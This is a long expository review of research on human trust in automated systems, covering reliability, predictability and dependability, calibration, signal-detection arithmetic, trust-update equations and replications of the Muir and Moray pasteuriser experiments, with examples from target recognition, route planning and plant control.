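# How Reliability, Predictability and Dependability Shape Trust in Automated Systems: Evidence from Combat, Route Planning and Decision Aids

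## Trust, and the three qualities said to produce it

Research on trust in automation is part of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It examines how people decide whether to follow, check or overrule a system that does part of a job for them. For example, a soldier may look through a sight with target-recognition software that draws a box round any shape it classes as an enemy vehicle. A box appears round a shape at the edge of a wood that the soldier cannot make out. The soldier has a few seconds to decide what to do, and knows that the software sometimes boxes a tractor and sometimes misses a tank. The decision depends partly on the view through the sight and partly on what the soldier thinks of the software.

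Since the 1980s, researchers have mostly called a user's opinion of the software "trust", and have held that it depends on how reliable, predictable and dependable the system is. They have applied this account to pilots using route planners, operators of process plants and, more recently, people who take advice from AI. The account is plausible, but much of its vocabulary comes from a survey of couples, and several of the words changed meaning when researchers applied them to machines.

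### Trust, dependence and performance

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a literature review by the engineers Lee and See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. According to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), nearly all later work on automation has adopted this definition. A soldier who can plainly see a tank faces no uncertainty, so he has no need to trust an automated aid that identifies it. On a practice range he is hardly vulnerable, because he loses little if he believes the aid and it is wrong.

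Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas some psychologists define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and others as the state of being at risk that follows from acting on that willingness. Lee and See drew on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A pilot may therefore trust an autopilot and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence, the trust people have in their own ability to do the task by hand, also affect whether trust leads to use. If Lee and See had defined trust as behaviour, a soldier who fires at the box because there is no time to check would count as trusting it, and nobody could then ask whether trust caused the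 soldier to fire.

Dependence is behaviour, which here means following the system, leaving it running, or handing it a task. People can depend on a system without trusting it, as when operators of simulated plants kept using an unreliable controller because they could not manage the plant by hand. Joint performance is how well the person and the system do the job together. For the soldier, it would be the number of vehicles correctly identified, with friendly vehicles hit by mistake also taken into account. More dependence improves joint performance when the system is better than the person at the cases in question and worsens it when the system is worse. Experimental evidence of higher trust is therefore not enough to show that dependence increased, or evidence of more dependence to show that performance improved.

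### Reliability, predictability and dependability

Reliability is the share of cases in which the system's output is correct. If the software correctly boxes or ignores 90 out of 100 shapes, its reliability is 90%. An engineer can measure this without asking any soldiers.

Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the system will do and when it will fail. Two versions of the software could both be 90% reliable, but one makes nearly all its mistakes on vehicles under camouflage netting, while the other makes mistakes with no pattern anyone can find. A soldier using the first version can learn to double-check vehicles under netting, but one using the second can learn only the overall error rate.

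Trust researchers use "dependability" to mean the user's judgment that a system can be counted on, especially when something is at stake. Two convoy drivers who have used the same route planner for the same months on the same supply runs may draw different conclusions from its record. One lets it choose the road through contested country, and the other uses a map.

A single reliability figure for a military decision aid can cover quite different kinds of error. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, worked through a ground-attack mission flown by one pilot with automated help. Some faults arise because such aids use rules of thumb, which usually give acceptable advice but occasionally produce a false alarm or a poor route plan. Others come from hardware, as when a tripped circuit breaker disables a subsystem.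 The rest are coding and data-entry errors, which produce wrong output from equipment that is working normally. The pilot may easily notice a dead subsystem but have no sign that a database entry is wrong. Raeth and Reising nevertheless treated all faults as equally significant, which they acknowledged was a simplification for demonstration.

### From couples to machines

Two of the three qualities, predictability and dependability, come from research on romantic relationships. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, surveyed established couples and divided trust into predictability, dependability and faith. Predictability concerned whether a partner's past behaviour had been consistent enough to forecast specific acts. Dependability concerned the partner's character; one item on the questionnaire asked whether the partner could be relied on to keep promises. Faith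 was a feeling of security that went beyond the evidence, to situations the couple had never faced. The three formed a progression from judging acts, to judging the person, to feeling confident about an uncertain future.

The survey is a weak basis for a theory of trust in machines. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel called it seriously under-powered, meaning it had too few participants for firm conclusions, and advised readers to treat its results as preliminary. He credited the 1985 paper with treating trust as a property of a particular relationship, whereas earlier psychologists had treated it mainly as a trait that a person carries from one encounter to the next. That idea applies fairly easily to machines, since a pilot can trust one autopilot and distrust another.

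The other source was the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 described trust as three expectations. People expect the natural and moral order to persist. They expect those in a role to be technically competent at it, as patients expect a surgeon to be. And they expect those with fiduciary duties to put others' interests before their own.

Bonnie Muir combined the two schemes in papers published in 1987 and 1994 and applied them to machines. As Jieun Lee explains, Muir drew a grid with Barber's expectations down the side and the couples' three qualities along the top. In the row for technical competence, a person first expects the machine to behave predictably, then judges it to be dependable by nature, and finally expects it to remain dependable. Muir defined predictability as the perceived consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation, and dependability as the extent to which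 operators can rely on the machine as a whole rather than on particular components. She defined faith as the expectation that the machine will cope with situations it has not yet met. She also predicted the order in which the three qualities would come to govern trust.

The list now usually used for machines replaces faith, from the couples' list, with reliability. Reliability is roughly what Barber called competence, in a form that an experimenter can count and set in advance, which probably helps explain its prominence in laboratory work. The names have also shifted. Lee and See's table of earlier theories calls the couples' first quality "reliability", while Rempel's own retrospective uses that name for the second. Lee and See regrouped all the qualities under performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They put predictability under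 performance in their text, but in their table they put another author's "predictability" under process. Anyone comparing two studies of "predictability" therefore has to check the questions participants answered, because the label alone shows little about what was measured.

The analogy between trust in machines and trust in people is weakest for purpose. Machines lack the motives that a human partner has, so Lee and See substitute the designer's intentions and whether the operator is using the machine within them. This is reasonable, but it means that faith in a route planner and faith in a spouse rest on different evidence, so a finding about one gives little reason to expect the same of the other.

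Engineers define dependability in their own way. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. A dependable system in their sense avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They define reliability, one of these components, as continuity of correct service, and trust as "accepted dependence", which is close to what psychologists would call behaviour. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, also treats dependability as an umbrella term and defines it as the "ability to perform as and when required". The qualities the term covers vary. Electropedia's superseded entry, *dependability* (2015), made it a collective name for an item's time-related qualities, and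 the current entry adds justified confidence that the item will satisfy its stakeholders.

So an engineer can certify a system as dependable before anyone has used it, and a psychologist can find that its users judge it undependable, without either being wrong. One advantage of the engineers' definition over a percentage of correct outputs is that it accounts for how bad the failures are.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of dependence

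A detection system can fail by missing a target that is present or by giving a false alarm when there is none. People can depend on it in two corresponding ways. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert or a recommendation. Reliance, in the narrow sense, is not acting or not checking while the system is silent or in control. A soldier complies by engaging the shape the system has boxed, and relies on the system by not scanning the rest of the wood.

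A single reliability figure is not enough to judge how far to trust the software both when it boxes a shape and when it doesn't. Suppose 100 shapes come into view, ten of them enemy vehicles, and the software boxes nine of the ten and nine of the 90 harmless shapes. It has classified 90% of the shapes correctly, but only half of the boxed shapes are enemy vehicles, while 81 of the 82 unboxed shapes are harmless.

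| | Enemy vehicle | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 (correct) | 9 (false alarms) |
| No box | 1 (miss) | 81 (correct) |

The software is right in 90 cases out of 100. But only nine of the 18 boxes it has drawn surround an enemy, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 50%. When it draws no box, it is right 81 times out of 82. A soldier who has heard "90% reliable" and applies that figure to every case will trust the boxes too much and the absence of a box slightly too little.

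The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the target is present. If 50 of the 100 shapes were enemy vehicles and the software were unchanged, it would box 45 of them and five harmless shapes. Its reliability would still be 90%, but its positive predictive value would rise to 90%. Soldiers who learned to trust the boxes in training with many targets would trust them too much in a sector with few.

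Misuse is depending on a system when one should not, and disuse is failing to depend on it when one should. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused their automated navigation system when it malfunctioned and they failed to step in before the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Complacency, or checking a system too little because it has usually been right, is a common explanation for misuse.

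Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large fall in capability produces only a small fall in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right moment. In the example above, a well-informed soldier would trust the software's silences but doubt its boxes, and a single rating of "the software" would not capture this difference.

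### How researchers measure trust and dependence

Most studies measure trust by questionnaire. One of the most widely used is a checklist published in 2000 by Jian and colleagues. They asked people to produce words for trust and distrust, had them judge how closely the words were related, and reduced the results to twelve statements, some about trusting a system and some about being wary of it. Researchers often reverse the scores on the wary statements and add all twelve scores together.

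That sum makes sense only if distrust is simply the absence of trust. But Rempel now thinks that distrust between people is a confident expectation of harm, whereas someone with truly low trust does not know what to expect. Checklist answers from 129 students in four flight-simulation experiments suggest that distrust of machines is also more than an absence of trust. The distrust statements formed a separate factor, only loosely related to the trust statements.

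Other questionnaires are based on theory. Madsen and Gregor's 2000 scale measures perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment separately. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues adapted three of these sets of questions to represent performance, process and purpose. The same 129 students also completed this adapted version, and their scores were only weakly related to their scores on the Jian checklist, though both are meant to measure trust in automation. If a scale includes questions about reliability, a more reliable system will also almost automatically get a higher "trust" score. Reporting perceived reliability separately shows how much of the increase comes from people noticing the system's record and how much comes from other changes.

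Calibration is harder to measure than to define, because there is no way to tell whether a trust rating of five out of seven matches 90% reliability. Ratings that rise and fall with reliability are evidence of resolution, but people might still trust the system too much at every level of reliability.

Researchers measure dependence by logging behaviour, such as how often people accept or override advice, how long they leave a controller in automatic mode, and whether they look at the raw data before agreeing. Logs avoid the wording problems of questionnaires, but researchers still have to interpret the recorded actions, and they disagree about how to do so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on people who make decisions with AI advice. It uses "reliance" for following advice in general, which includes what is elsewhere called compliance. The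 review selected 22 studies from 729 search results, all of which had used objective data to measure whether people followed AI advice appropriately, and found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance.

The review sorts the studies into three views, which can give the same sequence of events three different labels. Ten studies took what it calls the traditional view and checked only whether the final decision matched correct advice and departed from incorrect advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. They measured how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice and, separately, how often people who began right rejected incorrect advice. The remaining two took the "dominance" view and examined whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

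| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

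The second row is the case any designer would hope for, yet it counts as over-reliance under one of the three schemes. In the first row, a person who reached the wrong answer alone and then saw the AI agree counts as over-relying under the traditional view, although the advice may have changed nothing. The appropriateness view avoids that mistake but requires a first answer for comparison. Twenty of the 22 studies collected one by having people decide before they saw any advice. A soldier whose sight draws the box from the first glance has no first answer, so those scores cannot be computed for him.

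The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of the final decision. This reflects the joint performance of the person and the AI, but the literature uses it to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the 22 studies tested novices and that seven used a simulated AI, so even an agreed measure would have been tested on few people who do such work for a living.

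### What each kind of study can establish

Laboratory and simulator experiments are the best way to show cause, because the experimenter can set the system's reliability, assign people to it at random and observe what changes. But the participants are usually students or hired volunteers who have known the system for only an hour or two, and their mistakes have no fatal consequences. Vulnerability, which is part of the definition of trust, is therefore the hardest element to reproduce in a laboratory.

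Pooled analyses combine many such experiments, so they can estimate quantities that a single study cannot estimate precisely, such as the crossover point, the reliability below which a person performs no better with an aid than without it. However, their results are also affected by every inconsistency in how the original studies measured trust and dependence. Field studies, surveys and accident investigations involve real stakes and experienced users, but so many factors influence a signaller or a pilot at once that it is hard to attribute the outcome to any one of them. Accident reports also cover only cases in which something went wrong.

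None of these shows that a result from one task holds in another. That would require running the same comparison in two settings, which researchers have seldom done. Meanwhile, designers borrow results from other tasks. Raeth and Reising built their model of a combat pilot's trust on equations that John Lee and Neville Moray had fitted to data from people running a simulated process plant. In those data, trust depended on the current and previous time steps, and anything earlier was noise. Raeth and Reising added a longer memory and a term for danger because their reading of the literature suggested that combat would need them. They had no combat data to test either addition.

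## What the theories predict

A designer who borrows a result from another task needs a reason to think it will carry over. Researchers on trust in automation have mostly looked for such reasons in the theories of Muir, Lee and See, and, later, Hoff and Bashir. All three theories have implications for how trust changes when a system makes an error, when it is used in a new situation, and when its user switches to a different kind of system. They rarely give numbers. Numerical predictions come from equations that update trust after each success or failure, and from signal detection theory, which shows how useful an imperfect aid's advice is.

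### Stages, levels and layers

Muir expected trust in a machine to grow in the order that Rempel and colleagues had proposed for couples, from predictability to dependability to faith. If so, ratings of predictability should be the best guide to overall trust in the first sessions, ratings of dependability later, and ratings of faith last.

Muir also wrote trust as an equation, which in its simplest form adds up Barber's three expectations (persistence, competence and responsibility). Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that a sum may be too simple. A sum gives the expectations equal weight and lets a surplus of one make up for a lack of another, so an operator who is sure of the designers' good intentions could trust a controller that does not work. Muir proposed a fuller version that weights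 each expectation and adds terms that multiply them. In that version, obvious incompetence could cancel the benefit of good intentions, but Muir left the weights to be determined by experiment.

Lee and See kept the content of Muir's scheme but dropped its fixed order. They treat performance, process and purpose as three kinds of information that a user can receive in any order. Someone starting work with a new controller has no record of its performance but has probably read what it is for, so trust may depend on purpose at first and only later on performance as well. This would explain why early plant experiments found something close to the reverse of Muir's order. Allowing any order also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any result fits unless the researcher has recorded what the operators knew at the start.

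Users also infer one kind of information from another. A driver who knows that a route planner looks only for the shortest route can guess how it will perform in traffic, or can guess how a planner works by watching it perform. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the user sees. They also expect trust to be more stable when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one.

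Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in automation*, covered 127 experiments from 101 papers dated from January 2002 to June 2013. They sorted the results by the source of differences in trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as the weather, the difficulty of the task and the user's mood or workload. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes two parts of learned trust: what the user believes before first using the system, and what changes during use.

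Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give these layers rough timescales. Situational trust changes over seconds or minutes, learned trust over hours or days, and dispositional trust over years or decades. A one-hour laboratory study can therefore show how learned trust begins, but it can capture dispositional trust only as a difference between participants.

### An error, a new situation and a new domain

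If Muir's order is right, an error should reduce trust most when it comes early, while the operator is still judging the machine by its individual acts. An operator who already thinks the machine dependable can treat the same error as an exception. Lee and See give more weight to whether the operator can understand the error. After a passing fault, trust should fall and then gradually recover. After a permanent one, such as a software bug, it should keep falling until operators understand the fault and find a way around it. A large but constant error may therefore reduce trust less than a small, erratic one. Lee and See also expect operators to blame an error on the component that made it, provided they can tell the components apart.

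In Hoff and Bashir's scheme, an error changes learned trust but not dispositional trust. The change is larger when the task is easy, because people judge automation more harshly for failing at it. A soldier might keep trusting a sight that misses a tank hidden under netting, but not one that marks a barn as a target.

Suppose a convoy driver has used a route planner all summer and now has to use it in snow. In Muir's account, only faith extends trust to conditions the driver has not yet met, and faith develops last. The account therefore predicts that a long-time user will be willing to follow the planner in snow but a recent user will not. In Lee and See's account, even a recent user can judge whether to trust the planner in snow if they understand how it works. If it ignores road surface, for example, its summer record is a poor guide. Hoff and Bashir's situational layer implies that trust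 can change as soon as it snows, before the planner has made any mistakes.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a formula by Itoh and Tanaka that expresses a similar idea. Trust is 1 in conditions where the operator considers the automation dependable and 0 where the operator considers it undependable. Where the operator cannot predict what it will do, trust is somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on the operator's personality and experience. A rating of overall trust is then an average across all conditions, so two drivers could give the same rating but differ in how much they trust the automation in snow.

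The theories predict least about how trust carries over between domains, such as from route planning to target recognition. Muir's stages concern one operator and one machine, so trust in a second machine presumably starts from the first stage. Lee and See tie performance to particular goals, so a route planner's record is no evidence about a target recognition aid. Their concept of purpose covers only the uses that the designers intended. Hoff and Bashir's dispositional trust would carry over with the person, but it is only one of their three layers of trust. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, noted that existing models refer to "context" but seem to mean variations within a single domain, such as different tasks within transport. They called the effect of domain an open empirical question. These theories therefore give little support for applying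 a trust result from process control to combat.

### Trust against self-confidence

Trust alone does not settle whether a person uses a system, because the alternative is usually to do the job by hand. The usual rule is that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. Gao and Lee made this into a model in 2006, in which the preference for automation is simply the difference:

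$$\text{preference} = \text{trust} - \text{self-confidence}$$

At each step, trust moves part of the way from its previous value towards what the person currently believes about the automation's ability, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards what they believe about their own. Both attitudes therefore lag behind events.

Suppose a soldier's trust in the sight is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. By day his self-confidence is 0.8, so he identifies vehicles himself. At night his self-confidence drops to 0.5, so he follows the sight, although his trust in it hasn't changed. An observer who inferred trust from use would wrongly conclude that his trust had risen. Researchers have tested in plant control and route planning whether people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence.

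The rule can also keep trust low after a system is repaired, because a person who has switched a pump controller off can't see that it now works better. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust doesn't recover fully when a system improves. It could also explain why, of two people who start with nearly the same trust, one ends up always using the controller and the other never does. This problem is less likely with target-recognition software, because a soldier who ignores the boxes can still see whether they were right.

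The subtraction leaves out set-up effort and time pressure. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues observe, it also has no separate term for risk. That is a serious gap for combat, where the right choice may depend on the consequences of a mistake even when the two levels of ability stay the same.

### An equation for trust after each success or failure

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists three regularities that a model of changing trust should reproduce. A person's trust at any moment depends on their trust a moment earlier (continuity). A failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it (negativity bias). Trust settles as a person keeps using the same system (stabilisation).

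Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model with all three. It keeps two running totals for each user, α for good experience and β for bad. Predicted trust after task *i* is the good share of the total:

$$\text{trust}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}$$

After a success, α rises by an amount $w_s$ and β stays the same. After a failure, β rises by $w_f$ and α stays the same. The starting values of α and β represent the opinion that the user arrives with. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the fraction is its mean.)

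Guo and Yang illustrate the model with $w_s$ = 20 and $w_f$ = 50. Suppose a user begins with α = 100 and β = 50, so that trust is 0.67. A success on the first task raises trust to 0.71, whereas a failure lowers it to 0.50. If the system succeeds at 90 of its first 100 tasks, α grows to 1,900 and β to 550, and trust reaches 0.78. One more failure would then lower trust by less than 0.02, about a tenth of the drop from a failure on the first task.

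If the system has a constant reliability *r*, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

If successes and failures have equal weights, trust ends at the system's reliability, *r*. With weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust ends at 0.78 for a 90% reliable system and 0.48 for a 70% reliable one. When trust is already low, however, a success can change it more than a failure. A user whose trust has fallen to 0.10, with α = 20 and β = 180, would gain 0.08 from a success and lose only 0.02 from a failure.

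Two consequences of the equation are hard to reconcile with the theories. First, only the totals matter, so ten failures in a row at the start leave the same final trust as ten at the end. Lee and See cite evidence that early unreliability has a lasting effect, and that trust holds up better when a system starts well and declines than when it starts badly and improves. Second, every failure counts the same, whether it was a miss or a false alarm and whether or not the user could have predicted it, so the equation does not account for predictability.

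### How well the equations fit

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had watched for threats in images from four simulated drones, helped by an alert that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model learned from the other 38, then from that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's 1992 equation, which adds up previous trust, recent performance and recent faults, and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a 2015 model by Xu and Dudek.

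The margin over OPTIMo overstates the difference, because Guo and Yang removed OPTIMo's behavioural inputs so that all three models worked from the same data. Xu and Dudek had designed OPTIMo to infer trust partly from when people step in and take over. The new model's error also rose when it received trust ratings less often, from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Most people behaved roughly as the equation predicts, but the model fitted others poorly. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four people reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

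A more recent test gives further reason to doubt that one equation suits everybody. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust during two sessions. The researchers fitted models to the first session and used them to predict the second, with separate settings for good and bad performance. They then grouped people by how strongly their trust carried over from one moment to the next in each case:

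| Group | Share of participants | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | roughly symmetrical |
| Pessimistic | 33% | quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| Optimistic | 8% | quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

On this evidence, negativity bias describes a large minority. But the grouping ignored how strongly performance itself moved trust, and on that measure even the ambivalent group responded unequally to good and bad spells. Oddly, the pessimistic group's model has negative coefficients for performance, so finding survivors faster than usual slightly lowers predicted trust. Perhaps something other than performance drove that group's ratings.

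A single model for all 51 people had larger worst-case errors than models fitted to individuals or to groups. But the individual models sometimes did worse than the group ones, apparently because they were fitted to quirks of the first session that did not recur in the second. Williams and colleagues also found that the previous value of trust was enough to predict the next, and adding the value before it made little difference. This is only mild evidence against the longer memory in Raeth and Reising's model of a combat pilot, because the performance score already covered up to two minutes of past performance and nobody in the study was in danger.

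Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated both the people and the robots. The simulation reproduced the average strength of four of the eight influences on trust reported in a pooled analysis of earlier experiments. Trust losses were expected to outweigh gains by about 1.5 to 1, but the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55, even though each simulated failure counted for more than each success. Kalluri attributes this to the simulated robots repeatedly repairing trust after failures. Because the study has no new human data, it shows only that a single failure can count for more than a single success without losses outweighing gains overall. The same is true of Guo and Yang's equation, where one failure adds 50 to β and nine successes add 180 to α.

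All these tests concern ratings of trust. Lee and See report that Lee and Moray's time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators depended on a simulated plant's controllers. None of the models predicts how well the person and the system will do the job together.

### Signal detection and the aided decision

Signal detection theory dates from the 1950s and deals with decisions about whether something is present. An aid that searches images for vehicles scores each image by how much it looks like one that contains a vehicle. Images with vehicles tend to score higher than images without them, but the scores overlap. The designer chooses a threshold, and the aid gives an alert for any image that scores above it. The hit rate is the share of images with vehicles that cause an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without vehicles that do.

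A lower threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. Sensitivity, or *d′*, measures how well the aid separates the two sets of images, regardless of its threshold. It is the distance between the two sets' average scores, in units of their spread. Two aids with equal sensitivity can behave quite differently if one has a lower threshold.

If 50 of 1,000 images contain a target, an aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate gives an alert for 45 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 empty images.

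| | Target | No target | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Silence | 5 | 855 | 99.4% |

The aid is right 900 times, so its reliability is 90%. But only 45 of its 140 alerts are correct, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 32%. With a base rate *b*, a hit rate *H* and a false-alarm rate *F*, the general formula is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

The soldier's sight in the earlier example had the same hit and false-alarm rates, but one shape in ten was an enemy vehicle, so half the boxes were correct. Here only one image in twenty contains a target, so the share of correct detections drops to about a third. If one image in a hundred contained a target, the share would be 8%.

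Choosing an aid by its reliability can even lead to the wrong design. An aid that never gave an alert would be 95% reliable, because it would be right about all 950 empty images, but it would find no targets. More realistically, a designer could raise the original aid's threshold until its hit rate was 70% and its false-alarm rate about 2%, without changing its sensitivity. Its reliability would rise to nearly 97% and about two-thirds of its alerts would be correct, but it would miss 15 targets instead of five.

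If 32% of alerts are right and a person can't check which ones, acting on all 140 means responding to 95 false alarms, and ignoring them all means losing 45 targets. Acting on them all is better if losing a target is more than about 2.1 times as bad as responding to a false alarm (95 divided by 45). Otherwise, ignoring them all is better. Acting on about a third of them, because about a third are right, never beats the better of these two policies.

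An alert is more likely to be right if the operator has checked the image and confirmed it. Suppose an operator looks at the 140 images and, without help, correctly recognises 80% of the targets and 80% of the empty images. The operator confirms 36 of the 45 targets and wrongly confirms 19 of the 95 empty images, so 36 of the 55 confirmed alerts, or 65%, are right. This assumes that the operator and the aid make their mistakes independently. If the same shadows fool both, checking helps less.

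People seem to drift towards all-or-nothing policies. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 trials in which they steered a marker with a joystick while looking for threats in drone images. The aid made 21 hits, nine false alarms, 11 misses and 59 correct rejections, so it was right in 70% of its alerts and 84% of its silences. The students had to discover these rates for themselves. On average, they followed 29% of alerts without checking in the first quarter of the trials and 54% in the last. Few individuals were near the average, so the rise does not show that students were gradually matching their compliance to the aid's 70%. By the end, 31 of the 41 followed alerts without checking either more than 90% of the time or less than 10%, with roughly equal numbers in each group. When the aid was silent, 20 relied on it almost always and six almost never.

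As the students depended more on the aid, their scores for finding threats stayed about the same, while their steering improved. The aid seems to have helped mainly by freeing attention for steering, although practice may account for some of the improvement.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, varied an aid's alarm threshold while keeping its sensitivity nearly constant. Sixty students steered a simulated mining drill and switched screens to see whether a cart was full. The aids given to the four groups ranged from a 91% hit rate with 15% false alarms to a 67% hit rate with 3%. Students checked the cart more often when the aid gave more alarms, and they responded to at least 94% of alarms in every group, including the one with the most false alarms. Switching screens was easy and a full cart was worth a lot, so checking every alarm was sensible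 even for someone who thought poorly of the aid. The researchers measured responses rather than attitudes, so the experiment shows little about trust, despite the paper's title.

### What predictability adds at the same reliability

An aid might be wrong about 100 of 1,000 images, and its operator might be right about 80% of images unaided. If nobody can tell in advance which images the aid will get wrong, the operator does best to follow it every time and scores 90%.

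Suppose instead that all 100 errors fall among 200 images taken at dusk, which the operator can recognise at a glance. The aid is right about all of the other 800 images but only half of the dusk ones. An operator who knows this follows the aid on the 800 and judges the 200 without it, getting 160 of them right, for a total of 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. The aid is still 90% reliable, but knowing where it fails improves the result as much as cutting its errors from 100 to 40 would.

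The gain depends on the operator being better than the aid at dusk. If the operator also scores only 50% then, the overall score falls back to 90%, however predictable the aid's errors are. The operator must also have noticed the pattern. Experiments with AI decision aids have investigated whether people do. Finally, the operator needs high trust in the aid by day and low trust at dusk, which Lee and See call specificity.

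The aid's errors in the signal detection example have their own pattern, since 95 of the 100 are false alarms. If an operator accepts the aid's judgment when there is no alert and judges only the 140 alerts, with the same 80% accuracy, 855 of the cases without an alert and 112 of those with one will be right, or nearly 97% overall. Accuracy rises by almost seven points, but the operator wrongly dismisses nine real targets, which raises the number missed from five to 14. For a crew looking for survivors or enemy armour, that could easily be the worse result.

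## Experiments on plant control and fault management

In 1996 Muir and Moray reported the first tests of Muir's account, two experiments in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could switch its automatic controller on or off. Other researchers have since rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiments, with different results.

### The pasteuriser

Jieun Lee, who reprogrammed the simulation for a 2020 thesis, describes how it works. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve that sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to be reheated, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator adjusts the heating by hand, but can either type in a pump rate or leave the pump in automatic mode, where it matches the flow of incoming milk. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as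 possible without letting the main vat run dry.

Muir and Moray gave the pump two kinds of fault. It could deliver the wrong flow, or its display could show the wrong flow, and either error could be constant or random. After each run, operators rated their overall trust and answered questions about the pump, such as how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), how far they could count on it to do its job (dependability) and how well it would cope with other states of the system in future (faith).

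Trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that didn't affect the plant's performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and rejected the automation they distrusted, and the more they trusted it, the less they watched it. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to other equipment. Trust can therefore reduce the joint performance of operator and automation, since an operator who stops using a controller because of a harmless error loses its help and gains nothing.

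Faith was the best guide to overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. This order was the reverse of what Muir had predicted.

### The failed replications

Jieun Lee's first replication used 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. They trained for at least eight sessions and then ran nine versions of the plant, one for each combination of pump and display error. Three students let the vat run dry and crashed the plant, so the analysis covered the other nine. Their dependability ratings were the best predictor of their overall trust at all four points Lee examined. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for on its own.

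| When operators gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Last run of the fault-free plant | 69% | 90% | 52% |

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 version of this study as a failed replication. Lee then repeated the experiment with engineering students, half of them women. Dependability again best predicted trust at most points, but faith did once participants understood how all the subsystems worked. In two further experiments, published in 2022, dependability was also the best predictor at the start, and predictability and faith became more important later. One of these experiments recruited engineering students because the original had.

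Lee suggests several reasons for the difference. The Tsukuba students left the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, against 11.67% in the original experiment. They had grown up with automation, unlike people in the 1980s. They may also have found the pump hard to work by hand and so had to rely on the controller, which is close to what the dependability question measures. Some details of the old plant were also missing. Lee set the default flow at 20 litres a second, but a picture of the original display shows 80, and a smaller flow may have made faults harder to notice. Nine of the 12 students realised something was wrong but couldn't tell pump errors from display errors.

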